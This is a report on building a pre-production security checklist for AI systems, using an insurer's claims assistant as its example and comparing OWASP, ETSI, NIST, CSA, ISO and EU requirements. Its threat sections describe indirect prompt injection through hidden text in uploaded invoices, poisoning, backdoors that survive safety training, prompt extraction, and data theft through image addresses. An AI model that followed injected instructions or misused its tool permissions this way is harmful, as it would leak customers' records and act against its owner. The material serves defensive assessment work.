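# Security assessment of AI models and components before production: building a reusable checklist and keeping it current

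## What a pre-production security assessment of AI covers

In a pre-production security assessment, an organisation examines an AI system, or a component it wants to add to one, before it reaches live users and data. The assessor checks whether an attacker could make the system leak information, act against its owner or stop working, and whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Software teams have reviewed ordinary programs this way for decades. An AI model needs extra checks because its behaviour comes from its training data and the text it is given, and a source code review shows neither.

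Assessing the security of AI before production is a young practice. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% reviewed tools periodically before deploying them, 24% did so only once, and about a third had no process. These figures don't measure the quality of the processes, so the 64% can include both an organisation with a one-page form and one with a full testing team.

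The field also has no settled terminology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank what would most improve AI security. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for assessing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, so the second ranking deserves more caution than the first. The definitions below are working ones, and other documents use some of the terms differently.

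### Terms

A component is anything an organisation adds to an AI system that can change its security: a model, an adapter, a dataset, a prompt template (the standing text that wraps each request), a guardrail (a filter on what goes in or comes out), a store of documents, a tool or an agent. The definition is wide because a careless edit to a prompt template can undo a protection as thoroughly as a new model can. The gate is the point before production where someone allows, holds or blocks a component.

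At the gate, the assessor checks the component against a set of requirements. A requirement is one checklist item, worded so that a test, an inspection or a record can show whether the component meets it. Evidence is the file, log, test result or signed statement used to show this. "The model is secure" fails as a requirement because no evidence could settle it. The number of requirements and how strictly they apply depend on the risk tier. A risk tier is a class of use that the organisation defines by possible harm and exposure to outsiders.

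People often swap the words framework, standard and checklist. A framework organises the work. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, sort attacks into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A team can go down that list and notice a kind of attack it had forgotten, but the list sets no pass mark. (Cisco is a vendor, and in its comparison of frameworks only its own gets a "yes" in every row.)

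*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, has 13 principles. Each principle has provisions that use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. OWASP, a community project on software security, has its own verification standard.

The assessor fills in a checklist. One ETSI provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The matching checklist item might be "the hash of the file on our server equals the hash the developer published", and the assessor would record both hashes, the date and their own name as evidence.

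### The claims assistant

The rest of this report uses the example of an insurer that wants an AI assistant for its claims handlers. A customer files a claim and uploads invoices, photographs, and perhaps a doctor's letter. The assistant reads them, finds the policy terms that apply, looks up the customer's earlier claims, and drafts a summary with a proposed payment, which a handler approves or changes.

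The main model is open-weight, which means its developer publishes the trained numbers (the weights) for anyone to download. It is also self-hosted, which means the insurer holds the files and runs them on its own servers. The model is used with an adapter, a small file of additional weights that a contractor trained on the insurer's past claims. When the insurer's servers run out of capacity, requests go to a hosted model, which a commercial provider runs and whose files the insurer never sees. A retrieval store holds policy wordings, repair-price guides and customers' uploads, and software copies relevant passages from it into the model's prompt. A connector, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common way of linking models to tools), lets the model read records in the claims database and write notes and proposed payments into them. Because the model chooses which records to open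 and what to write, the assistant counts as an agent.

### Security and safety

If the assistant misreads a smudged invoice and proposes the wrong payment, that is a safety failure, because nobody intended it. If it proposes the wrong payment because a customer hid text in the invoice telling it to approve the claim, that is a security failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also distinguishes the two by intent, and illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It doesn't stop a deliberate attacker, who can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match. Stopping the attacker takes a code computed with a secret key. A control can therefore pass every test for accidents and still give no protection against an attack.

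Security and safety overlap in practice. Lin and colleagues point out that a breach can cause the harm that safety work tries to prevent, as when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, and that an unintended weakness, such as a model's readiness to trust what it reads, gives attackers a way in. The assessment still needs a defined scope. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes accidental flaws such as inaccuracy. An insurer that builds its checklist from such sources has to test separately whether the assistant reads invoices correctly.

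Safety and security also differ in how to decide that a system is ready for production. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that safety, as the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it, is achieved when the remaining risk is one that society tolerates. Security against an adversary who adapts has no such endpoint, only acceptance criteria that the owner chooses. Singhal's target is the safety frameworks of the large AI developers, but the point also applies to the insurer. Someone there has to write down what counts as secure enough, and those criteria will become outdated as attackers learn.

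### Threats that ordinary software review misses

Stolen passwords and unpatched servers threaten an AI system just as they do any other IT system. An AI system also faces the threats below, which a conventional code review would probably miss.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or plant it in content the model will read later, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers fixed this by passing the text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream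 of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and nothing in that process distinguishes the two. The article gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. David C thinks the flaw may never be fully fixable.

Poisoned training data changes what a model learns. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe one way an attacker can poison it. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so the attacker can buy a listed domain and replace the page. Poisoning a relatively small portion of the data can be enough. The insurer is exposed more directly, because its adapter learned from past claims and customers wrote much of that text. The retrieval store needs the same scrutiny even though no training takes place there, since researchers have steered a system's answers with a single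 crafted document. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoning after training, if at all, and requires them to document where public training data came from.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. It can come from poisoned data or from whoever publishes the model. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training, so the insurer cannot rely on its adapter to remove one. As a fallback, they advise treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage a bad output can do.

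Model files can also hide code. Some file formats let a file carry instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file, which can put ordinary malware on the insurer's server. This threat is easy to overlook because people think of weights as data. Scanners can catch some of this code, but they are much less useful against a backdoor, which is in the weights themselves. Vassilev and colleagues say that finding poisoned models takes new methods. A scan that finds no malicious code is therefore very weak evidence about how the model will behave.

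A model can leak data from its training set or from its prompt. Given the opening words of a passage from its training data, a model sometimes completes it with a real person's phone number or email address. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation, extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets. In the claims assistant, the prompt may contain a customer's medical letter. Data can also be exposed without an attack. The *AI Security Overview*, a community-written guide from OWASP AI Exchange, points out that a hosted model has to receive its input in readable form. Claims text therefore leaves the insurer's systems every time the fallback takes over.

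An attacker who fools a model can cause real loss by misusing the agent's permissions. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy": it holds rights that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using them. In the worst case, the attacker can do whatever direct access to the same tools would allow. OWASP AI Exchange lists three conditions an attacker needs to steal data: text of the attacker's choosing reaches the model, the model or a connected agent can read sensitive data, and one of them can send data out. Customers' uploads meet the first condition and the claims database meets the second. The assistant sends no email, but the third condition is still met if the handler's screen automatically loads images from addresses that the model writes, because an address can contain a claim record. Code review would not catch this, because the connector permits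 each of the database calls involved.

### Why one passing test is weak evidence

A test that an ordinary program passes today will usually pass tomorrow if nobody changes the program. Language models typically choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. Take an injected instruction that works one time in twenty. A single test misses it 95% of the time, yet an attacker who tries it twenty times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. (How many runs an assessor needs is a matter for the section on attack testing.)

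A single test would still not be enough with the randomness turned off, because the attacker also chooses the wording. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. A test that uses only one phrasing has the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues add that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. They also say that results apply to the time of testing and can change as new attacks appear or the model changes.

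### Who could attack the claims assistant

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers of generative AI by what they control: some of the training data, the model itself, the documents or web pages the model reads, or only the questions they ask it. The following list applies these categories to the insurer.

| Component | Who could attack it | What the attack might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | Its publisher; someone who swaps the download; an intruder on the insurer's servers | A backdoor in the weights, or code in the file |
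| Adapter and its training data | The contractor; past customers whose claims are in the data | Poisoned examples; private details that the model later repeats |
| Hosted fallback model | The provider's staff; anyone who breaks into the provider | Copying of claims text; tampering the insurer cannot see |
| Retrieval store | Any customer who uploads a document; staff who edit the price guides | Hidden instructions, or false prices |
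| Connector | Its supplier; anyone who can steer the model | Altered code; misuse of its rights in the database |
| Prompt template | Staff who can edit it | Removal of a protective instruction |

Among the possible attackers, the customer stands out because uploading a document requires no break-in or technical access, and the payoff is money. OWASP AI Exchange recommends asking what an attacker would gain, and gives an example relevant to insurers. A patient normally has no reason to fool a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph, but might if compensation depended on the diagnosis. A publisher who plants a backdoor in a widely used model could do far more damage, but probably wouldn't be targeting this insurer. This is a reason to start the assessment with the uploads and what they can reach, while still checking the model files.

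### The order of work

The steps of an assessment are, in order, inventory, tiering, checks, decision and re-assessment. ETSI's provisions support most of these steps, but ETSI does not present them as a single sequence.

It obliges organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, including how they connect. The connections matter as much as the assets because the retrieval store feeds both the self-hosted model and the fallback, so one poisoned document reaches both. The next step is tiering, for which the insurer has less guidance. ETSI leaves the choice of controls to the operator's own risk tolerance, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of tolerance because it depends so heavily on the use. The claims assistant reads outsiders' documents, handles medical details and influences payments, which puts it in a high tier on any sensible scale. A tool that rewords the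 insurer's public web pages would sit much lower.

File checks come before behaviour tests because loading a model to test its behaviour also runs any code hidden in the file. ETSI requires a risk assessment of external components, permissions limited to what the system needs to function, new evaluations of released models by those who intend to use them, and testing before deployment.

The decision at the gate is to allow, hold or block. If the insurer wants to use a component that is poorly documented or poorly secured, ETSI requires a written justification, a risk assessment and mitigating controls. Controls are not always enough, and David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

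The ETSI standard is less strict about re-assessment. It says that developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which is only a recommendation. The insurer needs its own stricter rule, particularly for the hosted fallback, because the provider can change that model without changing any files on the insurer's servers.

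## Which published standards to build on

Published material on AI security comes in several kinds. Threat lists describe attacks. Requirement standards contain statements for a tester to check, and control catalogues list the policies and records an auditor should ask for. Management standards describe how to run a whole programme, while laws set mandatory duties. It is easy to choose the wrong kind. For example, a management certificate provides very little evidence of how the claims assistant will handle a doctored invoice.

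### Threat lists

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and includes case studies. An assessor can check each technique to see whether the claims assistant is exposed to it and which requirement deals with it.

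The OWASP Top 10 lists are much shorter. On 2 September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order. Prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information is second, and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs) is third. Supply chain risks are fourth, poisoning of data or models is fifth, and unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up costs or exhausts capacity, is sixth. Misinformation is seventh. The last three are exposure of hidden context such as standing instructions, weaknesses in the vector databases behind retrieval stores, and improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it.

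Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is …* that excessive agency rose from sixth place. The claims assistant has this problem if its connector can write to every claim in the database when the handler has only one open.

The ranking is based on somewhat better evidence than in earlier editions. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, the editors tested the experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. I would still be wary of reading the order as a measure of risk to any one company, because incident records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, which leaves out undiscovered backdoors. Misinformation is also mostly a safety matter, so we can learn little about attackers from its rank.

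OWASP has a second Top 10 for agentic applications, which the insurer should read because its assistant chooses its own actions. Neither list contains pass criteria. OWASP describes both as awareness documents and points readers to its verification standard for the controls.

NIST's attack taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) belongs with these lists, but it is about to change. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition by Maia Hamin that focuses on attacks against agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December. A checklist that cites the taxonomy should therefore record which edition it used.

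### AISVS, a set of testable requirements

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes closest to a ready-made checklist. OWASP modeled it on ASVS, its older standard for web applications, and had released version 1.0 by July 2026. It contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. An assessor can check a requirement such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" by reading the schedule and the log of the last few changes. But the requirement doesn't specify an interval, so the insurer has to set one, or a company that changes its credentials every ten years could pass.

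The chapters cover more or less everything in the claims assistant:

| Chapter | Subject | Where it applies in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrity and origin of training data | Past claims used to train the adapter |
| 2 | Validation of inputs | Customers' uploads and handlers' questions |
| 3 | Model lifecycle and control of changes | A new version of the model or adapter |
| 4 | Infrastructure, configuration and deployment | Servers that run the self-hosted model |
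| 5 | Identity and access, for people and AI components | Handlers' accounts and the assistant's database account |
| 6 | Supply chain for models | The downloaded weights and the contractor's adapter |
| 7 | Model behaviour and control of outputs | Draft summaries and proposed payments |
| 8 | Memory, embeddings (text turned into numbers for searching) and vector databases | The retrieval store |
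| 9 | Orchestration and agents | The choice of which records to open and what to write |
| 10 | Model Context Protocol | The connector |
| 11 | Robustness against adversaries | Resistance to inputs designed to fool the model |
| 12 | Monitoring, logging and detection of anomalies | The record of what the assistant read and wrote |

Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is the baseline OWASP expects of any AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP thinks most production systems should reach at least this level. Level 3 is for organisations that must withstand sophisticated attacks, such as those in critical infrastructure and regulated industries.

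These descriptions could put the insurer at Level 2, because its assistant handles personal data, or at Level 3, because insurance is a regulated industry. OWASP tells organisations to choose a level by the system's risk profile but leaves the method of assessing risk to them, so the insurer needs its own risk tiers before it can choose.

OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework, a risk management method or a list of recommended tools. Its *Preface*, in a draft from March 2026, adds that every control must address an AI-specific risk and that general application security is out of scope. An insurer could therefore meet all 191 requirements and still have an ordinary flaw in the web page where customers upload their invoices. The insurer needs ASVS or its existing software review for that page.

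The final version of AISVS has 191 requirements, down from more than 400 in 14 chapters in the draft that the project's leaders described in their abstract for a conference talk on 25 June (Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues, 2026). Any tool or consultant's template built on the draft needs checking against the final text. The cut probably makes the standard more usable, since an assessor can work through 191 items for an important system, but some of the deleted items may have been useful.

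For each requirement, a companion wiki gives the attacks the control should stop, the steps and evidence for verifying the control, and notes on immature tools or open research questions. It is the first place to look when a requirement is short and the assessor doesn't know what would count as proof.

There is still little evidence that AISVS improves security. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes sending its questions to development teams before they build anything, and reports fewer redesigns and less repair work afterwards. That is plausible, because working out how an assistant separates customers' data takes less work at the design stage than after launch. But Blueinfy is a consultancy describing its own engagements, and it gives no counts or comparison group. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* is also enthusiastic, but Beard works for a firm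 that sells security testing.

### Control catalogues for auditors

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls with instructions for auditors that differ by role. The CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, released on 22 June 2026, is for organisations that use AI services. The insurer is a customer of the hosted model's provider, but it also runs a model and has built its own application, so the customer guidelines cover only part of its position.

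Each control has a short specification followed by steps for the auditor. The full specification for the control on agents is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditor checks for a policy on agent use, staff training, approvals based on risk assessments, monitoring of internal use, and documentation from suppliers. An insurer could complete all five steps while its connector still had write access to every claim in the database. Another control in the matrix covers least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions a task needs, but the auditor has to recognize that it applies to agents.

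AISVS treats the same subject more technically. According to Beard, its requirements for agents and connectors include limits on how long an agent may run, human approval for high-impact actions, authorisation for each tool, and screening of tool output for injected instructions. A tester can test each requirement on a running system.

The matrix covers the organisation around the system better than AISVS, which mostly leaves such matters to governance frameworks. An auditor using the matrix checks that the people who run the AI don't control its assessment, that supplier contracts contain security terms, and that someone has formally accepted the risk when a repair is delayed. The auditor also looks for AI tools that staff use without approval. An insurer that used only AISVS might test its assistant thoroughly but let the project manager who wants to launch it approve the results.

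### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies borrow from it. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in values the catalogue leaves open, and adding technical explanation.

NIST plans control overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the controls offer a technical foundation much like the one for any other software. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Older documents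 keep their old titles, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names.

So far the project has produced a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of one overlay (January 2026). NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The outline by NIST (2026) moved the target to between April and June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft at the start of December 2026. NIST plans to finish every volume in 2027 if resources allow. Given the two missed dates, I would not build a schedule around that plan.

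The outline also deals with predictive models, which are the wrong kind of AI for the insurer. Its two scenarios are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The volumes on generative AI and agents are meant to follow. The outline also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" baseline of controls in place, but many private companies don't.

Its method and sample adaptations are already useful. NIST starts from the attack taxonomy, matches each attack to existing controls, sets aside the controls that the organisation should already have, and adapts the rest. The insurer can do the same with its own controls. For the 11 sample controls in the summary table, NIST proposed adding explanation to all of them and setting a value for one, but didn't propose rewording any. If that pattern holds in the later volumes, a company with a mature security programme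 will spend more effort working out what old controls mean for AI than writing new ones.

### Management standards and general guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and corrections an organisation uses to govern its AI. Companies can be certified against it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has a similar scope but is voluntary and has no certificate. It organises the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Both help the insurer decide who owns a risk and how often to review it. I think Beard is right that governance documents don't prove that controls work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the hosted provider is evidence about how the provider runs its organisation, but only weak evidence about whether the model would follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

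The newest international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, deals directly with security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It gives information and advice but no pass marks. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary from the consultancy IsecT, says the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each explaining what the attack is, what it could do, and how to detect and reduce it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, which would help with the inventory.

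The same commentary criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. Accidents are outside the standard's scope. Insiders matter more here because the insurer's staff can edit the prompt template and the price guides. Requirements for those two components will have to come from another source.

ETSI's baseline is the main alternative to AISVS as a source of requirements. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that ETSI published it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026, and that it covers generative AI and applies to everyone from vendors to operators. ETSI is also preparing a technical report on applying the standard to generative AI. AISVS is more useful to someone who has to test a connector soon, because the baseline leaves much of the choice of controls to the operator.

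NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and less mature. NIST first issued it as an "initial preliminary draft", which comes before a normal public draft. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* describes its three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first is relevant to whether the claims assistant may go live.

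### What the law requires

The documents above bind a private insurer only when a contract, a regulator or a law refers to them. "Shall" in a standard marks something an organisation must do to claim that it meets the standard.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The threats it lists include data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The duty falls mainly on the system's provider, including any organisation that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name. If the claims assistant were high-risk, the insurer would be the provider.

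The insurer's claims assistant probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention claims handling. If the insurer later used the assistant's summaries of doctors' letters to set health premiums, that use would be on the list even though the components hadn't changed. The record for each component should therefore state what the system is for, and a change of purpose should trigger another legal review.

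A lawyer also needs to confirm the start date. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest.

The standard meant to support Article 15, *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft, dated May 2026. It comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and gives cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. Once such a standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The draft doesn't carry that presumption, but it is a reasonable guide to what regulators will expect.

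If the insurer operates in the EU, two other EU laws apply to the claims assistant regardless of its risk class. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data and gives health data extra protection. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to test their IT systems and manage the risk from IT suppliers, probably including the hosted model's provider. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduced reporting duties for manufacturers of digital products on 11 September 2026. These might affect the connector's supplier, but they don't apply to an assistant that the insurer built for its own staff.

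The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 lists | In use; new language-model list in 2026 | Nobody |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Released by July 2026 | Parties whose contract refers to it |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Customer audit guidelines released 22 June 2026 | Parties whose contract refers to it |
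| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper and one outline | Nobody |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | First issued as a preliminary draft | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Organisations that want the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published 14 October 2026 | Nobody; it is guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published 15 January 2026 | Organisations that claim to meet it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; start date to be confirmed | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
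| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Draft, May 2026 | Nobody |
| GDPR and DORA | In force | Insurers in the EU, with some exemptions under DORA |

### Gaps between the frameworks

The published comparisons are less reliable than they look for judging how much each framework misses, partly because their writers tend to have a stake in one of the frameworks. In Cisco's table, for example, only Cisco's framework covers everything. The table compares frameworks by topic, and a single vague sentence on a topic can be enough for a "yes".

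The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is more useful. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act. An assessor who finds excessive agency in the claims assistant can look up which controls the auditors will recognise. The method has two weaknesses as a measure of gaps. A vulnerability absent from all four lists can't appear as a gap, however serious it is. A link also records only a judgement that a control is relevant. The CSA control on agent boundaries is clearly relevant to excessive agency, but an insurer could complete the control's audit steps and still have a connector with more access than it needs. A better study would attack systems that meet each framework and count how many attacks succeed.

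The bodies behind several of these documents have started to coordinate. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) announced the Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) group, formed on 21 April 2026. Its founders are OWASP, SANS, NIST, CSA, the Center for Internet Security, the Coalition for Secure AI and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They plan to start by sharing their roadmaps and agreeing on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk. They don't plan to write another framework. OWASP's AI Exchange has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the members' standards. The taxonomy is built on the OpenCRE platform and is still in beta.

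The case for MOSAIC rests more on practitioners' complaints than on data. SANS Institute argues that conflicting guidance leads to incidents, and cites a survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills. Skills gaps can have many causes, and the figure doesn't show how many of these breaches involved confusion between standards. Still, anyone who has tried to reconcile two of these documents will find the complaint believable. ISO, ETSI and MITRE aren't among MOSAIC's founders, so some of the documents an insurer is most likely to encounter come from outside the group.

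OWASP's *AI Exchange* says it shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European standard for the AI Act. That makes it easier to reuse the same evidence across the three documents, but it also means that a threat listed in all three may reflect one group's judgement rather than three independent ones.

### The insurer's choice

I would use AISVS 1.0 as the base. It is finished, its requirements are specific enough to test, and it has whole chapters on agents and MCP, where the claims assistant is most exposed. The insurer should apply all Level 1 and Level 2 requirements, and add Level 3 in the chapters on inputs, agents and MCP, which cover the route from a customer's upload to a proposed payment. Applying Level 3 throughout would be defensible for a regulated company, but it would spread the testers' time over parts of the system that a fraudulent customer can't easily reach. The insurer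 should record the reasons for its choice, because a supervisor may well ask for them.

The team should use MITRE ATLAS to check the checklist for gaps. OWASP's Top 10 lists are quicker to read and better for briefing managers, but OWASP wrote AISVS partly to supply the controls for them, so they are unlikely to reveal much that AISVS missed. ATLAS is more likely to do so because it comes from a different organisation. Going through it will take longer, and many of its techniques will not apply, but any that apply and match no requirement will show where the checklist is incomplete.

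A few controls from the CSA matrix can cover what AISVS leaves out, mainly supplier contracts, assessor independence and formal acceptance of risk. The insurer doesn't need to adopt the rest of the matrix. It should continue its ordinary software review for its web pages and servers.

The checklist also lists legal duties as separate items, each with the relevant law and article, so that nobody treats them like the other requirements. A manager at the insurer can accept the risk of an unmet AISVS requirement for three months, but can't grant an exception to the GDPR.

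## Turning standards into a checklist that assessors apply alike

AISVS leaves many intervals, pass marks and choices of evidence to the organisation. Where nobody has settled them, each assessor falls back on habit, and two assessors can reach different results on the same connector. The insurer therefore needs to settle these points in writing before its first assessment.

### Inventory and risk tiers

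The inventory has one row per component, listing its exact version, supplier, and owner, the data it can read, the systems it can write to, and the shared services its traffic passes through, such as a login system or a network gateway. These shared services later determine which checks the component can skip.

A component needs two rows if its parts are exposed to different people. Staff write the policy wordings and price guides in the retrieval store, but customers write the uploads, so the store gets two rows. The assembled assistant also gets its own row, because some attacks only work across several components. An assessor who checked the uploads, the connector and the handler's screen separately could pass all three and miss an attack that steals a claim record through an image address.

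Four factors determine the tier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) prioritize AI systems that handle sensitive data, make autonomous decisions or have public-facing interfaces, which roughly covers the first three factors below. The fourth is whether the harm can be undone, since staff can correct some mistakes but cannot reverse a leak.

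| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Public text | Internal documents, ordinary personal data | Health data, payment details, passwords |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Only staff write what it reads | Contractors or suppliers write some of it | Customers or other outsiders write some of it |
| Power to act | Produces text for a person to read | Proposes actions that a person approves | Changes records, sends messages or spends money before anyone approves |
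| Difficulty of undoing harm | Staff can undo it the same day | Staff can undo it at a cost | Nobody can undo it |

A component is in Tier 3 if it scores high on at least two factors and in Tier 1 if it scores low on all four. Everything else is in Tier 2. The exception is a component that can weaken a control, which takes the tier of whatever that control protects. Another insurer could reasonably choose different cut-offs, but two people who apply these to the same component should get the same tier. If they disagree about a factor, they can record both values and use the higher. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) recommends this for disputed estimates of impact.

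| Component | Data | Untrusted text | Power | Undoing | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model | High | High | Medium | High | 3 |
| Adapter and its training data | High | High | Medium | High | 3 |
| Hosted fallback model | High | High | Medium | High | 3 |
| Customers' uploads in the retrieval store | High | High | Low | High | 3 |
| Policy wordings and price guides | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | 2 |
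| Connector | High | High | High | High | 3 |
| Prompt template | Medium | Low | Low | Low | 2, raised to 3 |
| Assembled assistant | High | High | High | High | 3 |
| *For comparison:* tool that rewords public web pages | Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 |

The connector scores high on power because it writes notes into a claim before a handler sees them. The override raises the prompt template's tier because the template contains protective instructions. Seven of the assistant's eight rows are in Tier 3, so tiering saves little work within a system like this one. It saves much more across all the insurer's AI tools, many of which never access a customer's file.

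The medium score for proposed payments is valid only if handlers really check them. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. If handlers approve hundreds of proposals in a row, each within seconds, and change none, the assessor should score power to act as high.

Assessors check Tier 1 components against the AISVS Level 1 requirements, Tier 2 components against Levels 1 and 2, and Tier 3 components against both levels plus the Level 3 chapters that the insurer has chosen.

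### From threat to requirement to evidence

Each checklist item starts from a threat. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in an invoice, the model follows it, and the connector opens somebody else's claim. The drafter first gives the threat its published identifiers so that others can look it up. It is LLM01:2026 (prompt injection) in the OWASP list for language models and ASI01 (agent goal hijack) in the agentic list. For ASI01, OWASP (2025) cites EchoLeak, a case in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

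Identifiers from the OWASP LLM Top 10 need a year because their meanings can change between editions. RAND, a US research organisation, ties numbered security controls to the threats they address, and uses LLM05 for supply chain vulnerabilities. In the 2026 list, which Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reproduces, LLM05 means data and model poisoning, and supply chain has become LLM04. A drafter who copied LLM05 without a year would trace a requirement to the wrong threat. Requirement numbers can also change, so OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* recommends citing them with the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

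The next step is to write the requirements that would stop the threat or limit its damage, and to name the evidence for each. One requirement is rarely enough. For example, RAND links strict input validation to prompt injection and at least five weaknesses in programming interfaces, but a reworded prompt can get past it.

The drafter can then trace the links backwards and consider deleting any requirement that has no linked threat or for which nobody can name any evidence.

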